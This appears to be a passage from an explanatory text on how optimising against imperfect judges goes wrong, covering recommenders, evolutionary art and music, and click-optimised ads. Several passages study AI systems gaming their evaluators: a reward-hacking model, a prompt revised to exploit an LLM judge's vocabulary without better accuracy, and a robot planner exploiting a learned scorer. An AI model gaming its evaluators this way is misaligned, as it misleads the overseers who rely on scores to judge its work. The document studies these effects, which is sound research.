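Selection can also do harm when the judge makes no random errors but sees only part of what matters. Writing an article's headline and doing its research both take time, but a reader choosing what to click sees only the headline.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a content recommender that affects four goods: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four amounts. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The designers measure only the first two goods. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit of each measured good and 7 of each unmeasured one, and the optimiser trades them off evenly.

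| Stage | Measured goods | Unmeasured goods | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Even balance | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

Early optimisation helps because the measured goods had been neglected. Once the measured and unmeasured goods are in balance, each further gain in the measured ones loses more value elsewhere than it adds, but the measure keeps rising, so it gives no signal to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, every unmeasured good ends at its minimum. Losses can be arbitrarily large if the unmeasured goods can fall far enough and if no good can grow without limit while total utility stays above a given level.

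Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar result for an AI system that divides limited effort among several aspects of quality. They build on a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which employees shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. The effect is weaker when the system also partly pursues the real goal. For example, suppose surface and substance matter equally, and quality in each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. If half of the system's motivation comes from total quality and half from a measure of surface alone, it puts 80% of its effort into surface instead of the ideal 50%. Substance drops by more than a third, but total quality drops by only about 5%.

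Both models assume that effort on one thing does nothing for the other. That is often false, since a writer who understands a subject well may also write a better headline. The two conflict most once the easy improvements to both have been made.

### Judging the unfamiliar

In an open-ended search, a candidate's value and the judge's error are unlikely to stay independent, because the search can reach candidates unlike any the judge has met. Experience with a few patterns leaves the response to others undetermined, as in the example of the small recogniser with three sensors. Peak shift can also make the judge respond most strongly to something outside its experience. The judge's errors are therefore likely to vary more widely as candidates become stranger.

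This alone can make a larger search worse, even when the judge's errors are normally distributed. If a search covers 1,000 familiar candidates, value again has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the winner scores about 3.6 and has an expected value of 2.9. A wider search might add 1,000 unfamiliar candidates with the same average and spread of value, but with errors that have a standard deviation of 2. One of these will nearly always win, with a score of about 7.2 but an expected value of only 1.4, about half that of the previous winner.

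Unfamiliar territory may also contain better things. If value there had a standard deviation of 2 as well, the winner would have an expected value of 4.6, and exploring would have been worthwhile. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that distance from the starting point doesn't determine how badly a search will go wrong. The search may move far in a direction where the judge stays accurate, or it may meet a serious flaw close to the start.

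Heavy tails depend more on the interest signal. The error in a five-star rating is limited, because nobody can give more than five stars. Views and shares have no such ceiling, and early views can bring more views. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that this kind of feedback produces heavy tails. They simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, and compared 100,000 versions of a simple recommender in a test that underestimated the drift. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with scores at the true rate of drift in the simulation. The version with the highest test score, 61,099, scored only 986 at the true rate, where the best version scored 56,539. They present this as suggestive, not as evidence about actual platforms.

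The budget problem will probably also arise in an open-ended search that runs long enough. Such a search has no target at which to stop, so it can continue after the improvements that help both surface and substance have run out.

### Errors that offspring inherit

Choosing the best of 1,000 finished candidates means selecting only once. In interactive evolution, each winner becomes the parent of the next batch, so the judge's errors can build up if the offspring inherit the traits that caused them.

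Animal breeders use a formula to predict how much of the parents' advantage passes to their offspring. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, gives it as response = heritability × selection differential. The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, and heritability is the share of the variation that comes from genes whose effects parents pass on. If the chosen bulls and cows each weigh 100 kilograms more than the average for their sex and the heritability is 0.3, their calves should grow up about 30 kilograms heavier than average. The rest of the parents' extra weight came from good pasture, luck and other things that calves don't inherit.

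A judge's errors divide in the same way. A user may pick a picture because she is in a good mood, which doesn't help the picture's offspring. But if she picks it because she has a weakness for eye-like shapes, the offspring inherit those shapes.

Dawkins's program shows fourteen offspring per round. Suppose each mutation changes the figure's value by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and its appeal to the judge's bias by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. The winner of each round then gains about 0.76 in value and 3.0 in bias. After 20 rounds, the figure has gained about 15 in value and 61 in bias. Picking once from 280 candidates, the same number of pictures, would add only 1.3 in value and 5.1 in bias. If passing moods caused all the judge's errors, 20 rounds would still add 15 in value, but the final score would contain only the last round's error of about 3.

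Repeated selection is therefore a powerful way to produce both value and error, and the long-run result depends on which stops increasing first. For example, an instruction manual can't be more than completely accurate. If its appeal to the judge's bias has no such limit, later rounds of selection will increase only that appeal once the manual is completely accurate.

Repeated selection can produce plants that nobody could have found by searching the original population. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* (Bodnar, Schroder and Scott, 2016) describes a maize experiment that began in Illinois in 1896. Over 100 generations, breeders raised the oil content of the grain from 4–6% to 20%, and in a separate line they raised the protein content from 8–12% to 32%.

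Bodnar and colleagues also bred maize using a deliberate proxy. They added a gene for a fluorescent protein, controlled by the same kind of genetic switch as one of the plant's own seed proteins, and bred from the ears that glowed most. After three generations, levels of the natural protein had risen too, even in seeds without the added gene. The proxy probably worked because the two proteins shared a cause, and a proxy that shares no cause with the goal doesn't have this benefit.

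Written instructions can pass on errors too. Wahi describes an AI system for finding defects whose prompt another program repeatedly revised, with a language model as the judge. One revision made the system use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of its explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision in identifying defects did not change. The system would then use the new prompt for every later case, so it would keep exploiting the same flaw in the judge. When a score is easier to satisfy than the real goal, a search tends to satisfy the score instead. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) concludes that an optimiser amplifies the flaws already present in such a judge's scores and discovers others.

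### A robot that searched too hard

A simulator can compute *V* for a simulated robot as how well it really performed, whereas nobody can measure *V* directly for pictures or articles. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) used this to measure the effect of harder search when a scorer trained on preferences guides a robot.

Their main tasks were making a robot called HalfCheetah run, making a one-legged robot hop, and using a robot arm to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. For each task, they first trained a controller to copy recorded behaviour. At every step, a planner then made 256 noisy variations of the controller's plan for the next 20 steps, averaged them with weights based on their scores, and carried out the first action of the result. Gentle search spreads the weight over many plans, while hard search puts nearly all of it on the highest-scoring ones.

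The scorers were small neural networks that learned from choices between pairs of clips. Crowd workers supplied 2,000 choices for each of the two walking robots. A program made most of the choices for the arm and included deliberate mistakes. Bakshi and Bose also judged some of the drawer and plate clips, without seeing the true scores. The table gives the average true return, which is the simulator's measure of success.

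| Task and training choices | Copied controller alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, 2,000 from crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, 2,000 from crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 from a program | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 from a person | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 from a program | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

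Hard search did worse than the copied controller in every row. With the 300 human choices, it left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, although the controller alone opened it every time. But human choices weren't always worse than the program's. On the plate task, 300 human choices gave 1,066 under hard search, compared with 499 for the program's choices on the same pairs. With 2,000 choices from the program, hard search became safe for the drawer but not for the plate. The hopping result is partly due to the planner, because the robot often fell over under hard search even with a perfect scorer.

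The exception was opening the window, where hard search raised the true return from 295 to between 375 and 392, however many choices the scorer had learned from. Adding noise to the plan lowered the return only a little on this task, and choosing among the noisy plans raised it by more. On the other tasks, the noise lowered the return further, and choosing with the scorers recovered only part of the loss.

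Developers usually test a scorer on held-out pairs, which they keep out of its training. The scorer that learned from human choices about the drawer predicted 97% of its held-out pairs correctly, the best result of all, but was the worst guide for the planner. Held-out pairs come from the same recordings as the training pairs, whereas the planner has to rank its own proposals. Among those proposals, a drawer scorer with 88% held-out accuracy had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return. The hopping scorer tracked the true reward poorly in the recorded data (correlation 0.08) but ranked the planner's proposals fairly well (0.66). Bakshi and Bose prove that a search can guarantee a gain only if scores and true returns correlate positively among the candidates it chooses from.

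The person also struggled with close calls, and could not tell 55 of the 300 drawer pairs apart. When Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Leaving out 55 random pairs gave the same result, but when they left out the 55 close ones, the drawer never opened. The planner mostly chooses between similar plans, so it needs the distinctions that the person couldn't make.

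The arm failed in two ways. With the program's choices, it moved into a corner that the recordings never covered and that the scorer rated highly. The scorer's estimate of the whole run rose as the true return fell, which is a plain case of exploitation. With the human choices, the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle, and the scorer's estimate of the run fell as well. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the planner choosing plans that scored well briefly but no longer did when it planned again.

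The experiment was small and used simulated robots. Two people made the human choices about the arm, and most of the results average 10 runs. The flaws it found were in a stand-in for human judges, not in the judges themselves, since anyone watching could have seen that the drawer was still shut.

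## What happened when people bred pictures and music by choosing favourites?

In four well-known projects, people did the choosing instead of a trained scorer: Karl Sims's evolved images, the screen saver Electric Sheep, the website Picbreeder and the music experiment DarwinTunes. If a search guided by human taste easily finds the weak spots in that taste, this should have happened in at least some of these projects.

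### Formulas and fractals

Sims, a computer-graphics artist, published his system in 1991. Each picture's genetic code is a formula that takes the position of a point and returns its colour. The formula sin(10*x* − 10*y*), for example, draws diagonal stripes, and one that uses only the distance from the centre draws rings. The program alters parts of a formula at random or swaps parts between two formulas, and the user picks favourites from a screen of the results. After enough rounds, the formulas can become too long and complicated for anyone to have written by hand.

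In 1993 Sims turned the system into a museum exhibit called *Genetic Images*, where visitors selected the pictures that would produce the next generation by standing in front of them (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011, *Picbreeder*). Several visitors could select at once, or carry on from where earlier ones had stopped. Sims also suggested measuring how much people like a work by how long they spend admiring it (Ekárt, Joó and colleagues, 2012, *Modelling the underlying principles of human aesthetic preference in evolutionary art*), although viewing time is as ambiguous a signal of interest as a click.

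Sims's formulas could include ready-made effects such as blurs and gradients. Secretan and colleagues point out that such ingredients bias the search, sometimes towards appealing pictures, but also away from many others it might have found. Some of the pictures' appeal therefore came from Sims's choice of ingredients rather than from visitors' choices.

In 1999, the artist and programmer Scott Draves took the idea outside the museum with Electric Sheep, a screen saver that uses idle computers to draw short abstract animations called sheep. Each sheep's genetic code sets the parameters of a fractal, a pattern with similar structure at many scales. Viewers vote for the sheep they like, and the popular ones live longer and reproduce. In *Dreams in High Fidelity*, Draves counts 30,000 computers and people in the network. According to the ISEA Archives, a record of electronic art, the project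 explores viewers' role in creating what they see.

Draves and several colleagues later compared viewers' votes with each sheep's fractal dimension, which measures how densely a pattern fills the plane, from 1 for a smooth line to 2 for a solid area. Viewers preferred intermediate values to either extreme. On this measure, at least, a search that followed the votes would settle at intermediate values instead of moving towards an extreme.

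Users could also design sheep by hand and add them to the gene pool. After analysing 11 weeks of data, Draves (2005) concluded in *The Electric Sheep Screen-Saver* that the system amplified its participants' creativity more than it optimised a score. Evolution mainly extended what people had put in. That makes Electric Sheep a poor test of exploitation, in which a search succeeds in raising its score but does so for the wrong reasons.

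### Breeding loops by popular vote

DarwinTunes comes closest to a controlled experiment. Bob MacCallum, a mosquito geneticist at Imperial College London, built it with colleagues to find out how much listeners alone can shape music. *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) reports on 2,513 generations of short sound loops, which 6,931 people rated.

Each loop lasted eight seconds, and a small computer program encoded its notes. Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012) explains that every loop had four bars of four beats and used the conventional Western twelve-tone scale. The sounds were artificial, built from sine waves, so that a listener's dislike of a particular instrument, such as the accordion, would not affect the result. The population held 100 loops at a time. Listeners rated each loop on a five-point scale from "I can't stand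 it" to "I love it". Whenever 20 loops had ratings, the software dropped the bottom ten and paired the top ten at random. Each pair's offspring combined both parents' code, with a few random mutations.

The listeners gave 85,533 ratings to 50,480 loops, or about 1.7 per loop. The average listener rated about 12 loops, which is less than two minutes of music.

To test whether the loops had improved, the researchers asked people to rate loops from different generations side by side. Ratings collected during the run couldn't show this, because listeners may have judged each loop against the others they had just heard. Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* reports that people in this test preferred the more evolved loops, without knowing which generation each came from. Average appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off, according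 to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*.

As the loops became more appealing, music-analysis software measured increases in their chord clarity (how closely the notes fit recognisable chords) and rhythmic complexity. Both levelled off at about the same time as appeal did. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a review of research on cultural evolution, notes that the loops had moved towards the harmonies and rhythms of Western pop. Armand Leroi, one of the experimenters, compared the loops to electronic dance music and suspected that the website had attracted "little ravers".

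### Why the loops stopped improving

The loops stopped improving, apparently before listeners had what they wanted. The researchers estimated which combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity would please people most, and the loops had not reached it.

MacCallum and colleagues looked for the cause with the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average into two parts:

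change in average = effect of selection + effect of transmission

Average appeal changes between generations through selection, which contributes the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the average, and transmission, which contributes the average difference between offspring and their parents. Suppose the loops have an average appeal of 3.0 and the chosen parents average 3.4. If mixing and mutation make the offspring 0.1 worse than their parents, the next generation averages 3.3. If they make the offspring 0.4 worse, the average stays at 3.0, even though listeners are still choosing the better loops.

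In DarwinTunes, most of the slowdown came from this second part. Cutting up and altering a loop does more damage when the loop is polished than when it is random. In a commentary summarised by the BEACON Center, which studies evolution, Chris Adami attributes the slowdown to sexual reproduction. Successful loops tended to combine clear chords with complex rhythms, and mixing two parents' code probably separated features that worked well only together.

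The earlier calculation with biomorphs assumed that a mutation is as likely to improve a figure as to spoil it, so value and the judge's bias could both build up with each round. DarwinTunes shows that this assumption can be too optimistic. It also suggests that poor copying partly protects listeners, because an elaborate combination of notes that exploited them would be as hard to pass on as a good melody.

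The small number of ratings probably also made the loops improve more slowly. With fewer than two ratings each, many loops must have been kept or discarded because of one listener's passing mood. But this would slow progress at every stage, so it doesn't explain why progress stopped after 600 generations.

### Pleasant tunes that moved nobody

In *Jericho / VI :: Crowd-Sourcing*, the critic Elliott (2012) quotes MacCallum as saying that the tunes "didn't offend anyone but didn't really move anyone, either". Elliott calls the tunes complex but empty, and argues that mass voting favours whatever is least objectionable.

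The selection rule lends this some support. The totals imply about 20 new loops per generation, so each of the ten parents in a batch contributes, in effect, two. Suppose every listener gives a mildly liked loop a 4, while a divisive loop gets a 5 from half of them and a 1 from the other half. If a 4 is enough to reach the top ten, the mildly liked loop always reproduces, and its descendants double in number each round until they compete with other mildly liked loops. If only one person rates the divisive loop, it reproduces half the time, so its descendants stay at about the same number on average. With more ratings per loop, the divisive one does even worse, because its average score is only 3.

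A simpler explanation for the blandness is that the loops are too short. Sharon Levy, who teaches music literature at the Juilliard School, told Inside Science that the program offers few choices because it deals in very short segments. Much of what people value in Western music lies in how a composer arranges and transforms material over a longer time than these eight-second loops of sine waves allow. An experiment could separate the two explanations by letting individuals breed loops alone with the same program. If even their own favourites failed to move them, the cause would be the loops rather than the voting. MacCallum said that the program could make "pretty good music" in the hands of one user, but that remark is no substitute for a comparison.

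DarwinTunes is weak evidence for or against exploitation. Listeners who compared generations confirmed that the later loops were more pleasant, which was the only quality the original raters had been asked to judge. But these listeners made the same kind of quick judgement as the raters, and an informed one would require living with the loops for a while. Leroi and his colleagues played them at small parties and found them danceable, but he admitted that "you don't want to listen to them all night". The loops seem to have modest value that fades with listening, which is about what most people expect of a ringtone. *DarwinTunes and Cultural Reductionism*, an essay from New Music USA, questions whether pleasantness is a fair measure of music, but that is an objection to the goal and not a claim that listeners were fooled.

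It is also unclear how far the DarwinTunes result applies to ordinary music. Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, object that people change music as they copy it, often without noticing, in directions that suit human memory and habit, rather than making rare, random errors. In experiments by Kirby and colleagues, each person learned a made-up language from the previous learner's attempts. Over several rounds the languages acquired basic properties of real ones, although nobody selected anything. In DarwinTunes the computer made the changes at random, so the listeners' choices must have produced the chords and rhythms. When people also make the candidates, as with the hand-designed sheep, the result may suit human taste because of the makers, the judges or both.

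### What people's choices follow

Ekárt and colleagues studied what people respond to when they breed pictures. Their website showed 16 greyscale pictures generated by formulas, much like Sims's, and the user picked two as parents. The next screen showed the parents, 13 of their offspring and one new random picture. The researchers used greyscale because people in earlier trials had struggled to choose when they liked one picture's colours and another's shapes. In all, 137 people took part in 498 sessions.

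The researchers calculated four published measures of beauty for every chosen picture:

- whether the changes in brightness across the picture follow a bell curve, as they do in many works of fine art
- how complex the picture is compared with the formula that draws it
- how varied its brightness is compared with the length of the formula
- how the variety within each quarter of the picture compares with the variety of the whole.

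The researchers looked for the pair of measures that best matched each user's choices. A choice counted as following a pair unless a previously chosen picture was at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. By this standard, users followed their best-matching pair more than 79% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. If two measures varied randomly and independently, a new picture would still pass the test against two earlier ones about 61% of the time. Picking the best of six possible pairs for each person raises that percentage further.

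After at least 25 generations, the program took over from the user and bred new pictures for 16 generations, using the pair of measures that fitted that user. The user then rated the best one, and most people disliked it. The formulas could include random noise, which looks like static on an old television and scored higher than any other building block on three of the four measures. Noise appeared 320 times in the automatically bred pictures but in only 40 of those that people had bred and chosen as their best. When the researchers ran 24 further sessions without noise, eight users liked the automatic picture, ten were neutral and six disliked it.

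The formulas were therefore much easier to exploit than the people they were modelled on. Users had also seen noise, but mostly passed over it. This shows that people can reject a whole class of empty pictures without a rule, though it doesn't mean they are hard to exploit in general.

People also differ in what they reward. *Modelling human preference in evolutionary art*, by Ekárt, Sharma and Chalakov, reports a smaller study of four users. The measure of complexity relative to the formula rose steadily when computer scientists chose the pictures, but showed no clear trend when graphic designers did. The designers also tended to stop sooner. Four people are too few to support conclusions about the two professions, but if the difference is real, a search might drift towards complicated pictures with some judges and not others.

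### Tired judges

Breeding pictures is fun at first but becomes a chore. Secretan and colleagues cite a review by Hideyuki Takagi which found that one person usually lasts 10 to 20 generations, often too few to produce anything notable. Ekárt and colleagues worried that bored users would give up or click at random, but needed 25 generations to measure a user's taste reliably. The average session lasted about 25 generations, so most people stopped at the minimum.

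Four users did far more than the others, completing 39, 53, 69 and 86 sessions, for a combined 247, or half of the total. A few enthusiasts, whose taste may be unusual, can thus account for much of the result even in a system with many users.

Users typically took less than 50 seconds over each screen, which allows about three seconds per picture. Boredom and haste probably have different effects. Bored users may click at random, which slows the search without favouring any kind of picture. Users who choose quickly but attentively favour pictures that work at a glance, which might lead the search to produce striking but shallow results. Testing this would require people to choose among the same pictures twice, first at a glance and then at leisure.

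One remedy is to offer tired judges better candidates. In *Promoting Creative Design in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Kowaliw, Dorin and McCormack (2011) asked people to breed a pleasing image from pictures that tiny programs paint as they move around a canvas. One version of the search favoured pictures likely to have unusual offspring. It described each picture by how much its hue, saturation and brightness varied, sampled ten offspring, and checked whether several of them fell in a region where none of 1,200 comparison pictures did. Users consistently rated this version more "creative" and "novel" than two others, one aided by random search and one by a simpler measure of difference. At least some of the sameness of bred pictures therefore comes from what the program offers rather than what people choose. The result concerns variety rather than quality, since Kowaliw and colleagues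 note that a creative system need not produce pleasing pictures.

### Picbreeder

Picbreeder dealt with fatigue by letting one person carry on where another had stopped. Kenneth Stanley and his students at the University of Central Florida built it as a website where anyone could breed pictures and publish the ones they liked. A visitor could start from random pictures or *branch* a published one, copying it and continuing to evolve the copy. The original stayed on the site for others to branch. If ten people in a row each bred a picture for 20 generations, the final picture would result from 200 generations of choices, though nobody had to sit through more than 20.

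A picture's genetic code is a small network of mathematical functions, such as waves and bell curves, that turns the position of each point into a shade. The networks start very simple, and mutation adds functions and connections over the generations, each giving the picture a new way to vary. Secretan and colleagues chose this method, called NEAT, because it doesn't confine the search to a fixed set of possibilities. They also left out the ready-made effects that had helped Sims's pictures look good.

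By 2011, users had published more than 7,000 pictures after more than 140,000 generations of breeding, or about 20 generations per published picture. Takagi found that people tire after about that many. The site had received almost 90,000 visits, but most visitors showed little interest in breeding, and a small core of users did much of it. Secretan and colleagues concede that the results are not as good as the work of expert artists.

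Some of the pictures nevertheless look like things such as faces, butterflies, skulls and cars. The car became the best-known example because of how Stanley found it. He started from another user's picture of an alien face, not trying to make a car, and as he bred it further the eyes moved down until they looked like wheels. A search that scored pictures by their resemblance to a car would have discarded the face long before that happened.

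Stanley and a colleague later tested this idea more formally. They ran automatic searches for pictures that Picbreeder users had published, using the same kind of networks but keeping whatever looked most like the target picture. The searches mostly failed to recreate the more complex pictures, even when they ran for far more generations than the users had needed. The stages on the way to a skull often don't look like a skull, so resemblance is a poor guide until the search is almost finished. The users had reached these pictures because each of them kept something interesting in its own right.

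### Symmetry and faces

Bred pictures are often symmetrical, and people often see faces or animals in them. But the encoding produces a good deal of symmetry before anyone chooses, so these features don't prove that the pictures exploit a human weakness for symmetry and eyes.

In a Picbreeder network, for instance, a bell curve applied to the horizontal position gives the same value at equal distances left and right of the centre. If the picture depends only on that value and on height, its two halves match. A single function is enough to make a symmetrical picture, whereas someone painting it point by point would have to match every pair of points. The symmetry of Dawkins's biomorphs also comes from the drawing routine and the genes he added for it.

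Ekárt, Sharma and Chalakov counted the ingredients of 44 attractive pictures that they had bred themselves. Nearly 64% of the variables were polar coordinates, which give a point's angle and distance from the centre and tend to produce rings and rays. Three of their examples are named *Spider*, *Flower* and *Fish*. This suggests a taste for radial patterns but can't confirm it, because they did not count the ingredients of rejected pictures, which might have used polar coordinates just as often. In the larger study, five of the six most common ingredients were the same in pictures bred by people and pictures bred by formula, so those five reveal little about human taste.

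Makin, Bertamini and colleagues (2016) provide better evidence in *A Gaze-Driven Evolutionary Algorithm to Study Aesthetic Evaluation of Visual Symmetry*. They gave patterns a gene that controlled their symmetry, and used an eye tracker to breed from the patterns that attracted and held people's gaze. When people looked for the patterns they preferred, symmetry increased over the generations, though less than when they were told to look for symmetry. When they looked around freely, it did not increase at all. People do like symmetry, then, but they tolerate some imperfection and don't seek it out unless they are judging. The study also shows that the same people can breed different patterns from the same starting point, depending on why they are looking.

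Faces in bred pictures probably depend on both the encoding and users' choices. An encoding that readily makes symmetrical blobs will often place two dark spots side by side, and people are quick to see these as eyes. A user who notices them may keep the picture and breed it until the face is clearer. To measure how much each cause contributes, researchers could mix published pictures with random ones from networks of the same size, then ask people who bred none of them which ones contain faces. Even a strong preference for faces would not be exploitation if the user wanted a face and still enjoyed it the next day.

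### Why changing interests may protect a search

DarwinTunes combined everyone's ratings to decide which loops survived in a single population. Secretan and colleagues warn that people's preferences often conflict, so pooling them can give mediocre results that fully satisfy nobody. Picbreeder instead let each person follow their own branch, to collect pictures that interested at least one user. A picture that only one person liked could still stay on the site and have descendants.

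This arrangement should make exploitation harder. A quirk of one user's taste affects only the branches she works on, and the next user can start from an earlier picture that doesn't appeal to that quirk. If a picture attracts people mainly because it is surprising, the tenth picture of the same kind will attract them less, and they will breed something else. In a search with one fixed score, by contrast, a trick that scores well will keep scoring well. Branching also provides a second check on published pictures, because breeding from someone else's picture for 20 generations shows more interest in it than a single vote does.

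The argument has gaps. A new judge's interest doesn't show that the first judge would still approve. Changing interests also don't help against a bias that everyone shares and nobody tires of. If all users were drawn to eyes, eyes would spread through every branch, much as white stripes attract every gull chick. A large archive doesn't help either if visitors look only at its most popular pictures, because their choices then come to resemble one pooled vote.

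Picbreeder and DarwinTunes differed in more than how they treated individual taste. Picbreeder's pictures could become more complex without limit, whereas DarwinTunes loops had to stay eight seconds long. Picbreeder users could also go back to a good picture at any time, while a good DarwinTunes loop disappeared after breeding, leaving only altered offspring. Either difference might account for much of Picbreeder's variety. A fair test would run the same encoding twice with the same number of people, once with pooled votes and once with branches, and ask participants a month later which pictures they still wanted to keep.

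## What do generators produce when clicks are the reward?

Unlike Picbreeder's users, visitors to a website can breed pictures without knowing it if a program counts each click as a vote. In 1998 Richard Gatarski, a doctoral student at Stockholm University, tried this with banner advertisements in the online record shop Boxman.

*Evolutionary Banners*, a later blog post about the experiment, describes the method. Each banner had four areas, which could show content such as the artist's name, the album title, a picture or a slogan, in a choice of five fonts and two colours. The program made 20 banners at random, measured each one's *click-through rate* (the share of displays that lead to a click) and bred the next generation from the most successful. Over 11 days and nine generations, the average rate rose from 0.95% to 1.41%, while control banners that did not evolve stayed at about 0.7%.

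The gap between 1.41% and 0.7% exaggerates what breeding achieved, because the evolving banners were already ahead in the first generation. A fairer measure is the rise in their own click rate, which was almost half. The click rate of the five best banners in each generation rose from 1.3% to 2.6%, but picking the best five after counting the clicks also favors banners that were lucky.

In the last generation, the phrase "click here" contributed a great deal to a banner's success, although it gives no information about the record. Hofacker and Murphy had earlier varied one line of text on otherwise identical banners, and "Click here" drew more clicks than "Click here to find your soulmate". People may have to click such a banner to learn what it is for, so leaving information out can raise the click rate. Gatarski could not easily trace sales to a banner, and he assumed that more clicks would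 lead to more sales.

According to *Morphing Banner Advertising*, click-through rates for banners fell from about 0.5% in 2001 to 0.1% in 2010. People may have learned to ignore banners. If so, a trick that wins clicks one year could fail the next.

### The "ugly widget generator"

Ascend, a commercial system that Sentient Technologies launched in 2016, evolves whole web pages. *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) calls it a "massively parallel version of interactive evolution" because huge numbers of visitors judge the designs by using the site. Ascend scores each design by its *conversion rate*, the share of visitors who do what the site's owners want, such as signing up or buying something.

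Their main example is a site that helps people find online education programmes. Its owners had already refined the search box by hand with standard testing tools. The site's designers listed nine elements to vary, such as colours and the button text, and gave each one two to nine options, which makes 381,024 possible designs. Ascend started with 37, most of them close to the original. In each generation it tried every new design on typically about 2,000 visitors, kept the better half of all the designs and bred replacements for the rest.

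A conventional test compares two pages until the difference is statistically clear. Ascend relies on much weaker evidence. At a conversion rate of 5.6%, chance alone typically shifts the result from 2,000 visitors by about 9% in either direction. Ascend therefore drops some good designs early, but it tests lucky survivors on more visitors.

After 60 days, four generations and 111 designs, the best design converted 8.22% of visitors, 46.6% more than the original's 5.61%. In a separate test afterwards, the top three designs beat the original by 43.5%, 37.1% and 28.2%. The makers' demonstration page, *How Ascend Finds Effective, Surprising Webpage Designs*, gives a range of 38 to 45%. The best design kept most of its lead, but the separate test had only about 6,500 visits. If these were split equally among the original and the three challengers, the best design's true gain could plausibly be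 anywhere from about 13% to 74%.

The winning designs had bright backgrounds and a white button with black text that read "Get Started" or "Find my Program" instead of the original's "Request Info". *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, 2020) describes the original design as elegant and the evolved one as brash, with neon colours and strong contrast. The system produced similar designs so often that the designers nicknamed it "the ugly widget generator".

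The designers had included those colours among the options but had missed the combination. A coloured background helped if it stood apart from the page's fixed blue banner without competing with it, and the white button then stood out against the background. Miikkulainen and colleagues attribute much of the gain to colours that drew attention to the box and made it clear where to click.

### Counting sign-ups

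The demonstration page describes success as getting the user to click the search button, so any visitor who clicks counts as one conversion, whether or not the new box helped them. A visitor who wanted a course and had overlooked the plainer box was better off with the new one. Another may have clicked idly because the box was bright, then left at once.

Out of 10,000 visitors, the original design would get 561 to click and the best evolved design 822. Suppose that half of the original 561, about 280 people, found a suitable course. If half of the 261 additional people did too, the total would rise to 411. If none of them did, it would stay at 280, and the share of satisfied clickers would fall from 50% to 34%. In that case the whole gain would be exploitation, even though everyone who would have found a course with the original design still found one. The conversion rate would be the same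 in both cases, so to tell them apart the site would have to follow visitors as far as enrolment, and preferably ask them later whether the course was worth taking.

The "ugly" in the nickname was the designers' opinion of how the box looked, but visitors had come to find a course, and a garish button may serve them better than an elegant one if they are more likely to notice it. Miikkulainen and colleagues point out that Ascend could select for any outcome that a site can measure, including whether users stay with the site. Staying would reflect informed judgement better than a single click does, though people also return to sites out of habit.

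### Text trained and selected on clicks

Ascend could only recombine options that people had supplied, whereas training a language model on clicks can lead it to write text that nobody supplied.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained to rewrite advertisements. AdLlama suggests variations on an advertiser's text, and the advertiser chooses which ones to run. Meta trained a reward model on about 7 million pairs of human-written advertisements that differed only in their text, counting the text with the higher click rate as the preferred one. It then used the reward model to guide AdLlama's training. On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with the higher click rate only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

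Even this weak guide raised click rates. In a ten-week test in 2024, Meta gave AdLlama to about half of 34,849 American advertisers and gave the others a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, with a margin of error from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers using AdLlama also ran 18.5% more text variations. Facebook shows the variations that perform best, so some of the gain may come from having more to choose from. Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal, and report no results for purchases.

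Meta has also used a predictor to help choose messages, without retraining the model that writes them. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) started from promotional emails written by people. A language model wrote five new versions of an email, a predictor trained on past experiments ranked them, and the language model used the ranking to write five more. After human review, they tested 40 of these refined messages against ten human-written ones on 5.1 million recipients. The best refined message had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human-written one. In two smaller tests, the leads were 46.7% and 36.2%.

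These figures overstate how much better the language model wrote. The main test compared the best of 40 messages with the best of ten, which favours the larger group. Only 22 of the 50 messages beat the human average, and humans wrote at least two of those, so at most half of the refined messages did. The method succeeded by producing a few very successful messages among many ordinary ones and then testing them on real recipients to identify the best. The predictor alone could not have identified them. The message it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50, and the winner was 19th in its ranking.

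People decide whether to open an email before reading it, so an open rate measures a first impression. Lee and colleagues do not report whether the winning messages led to more purchases.

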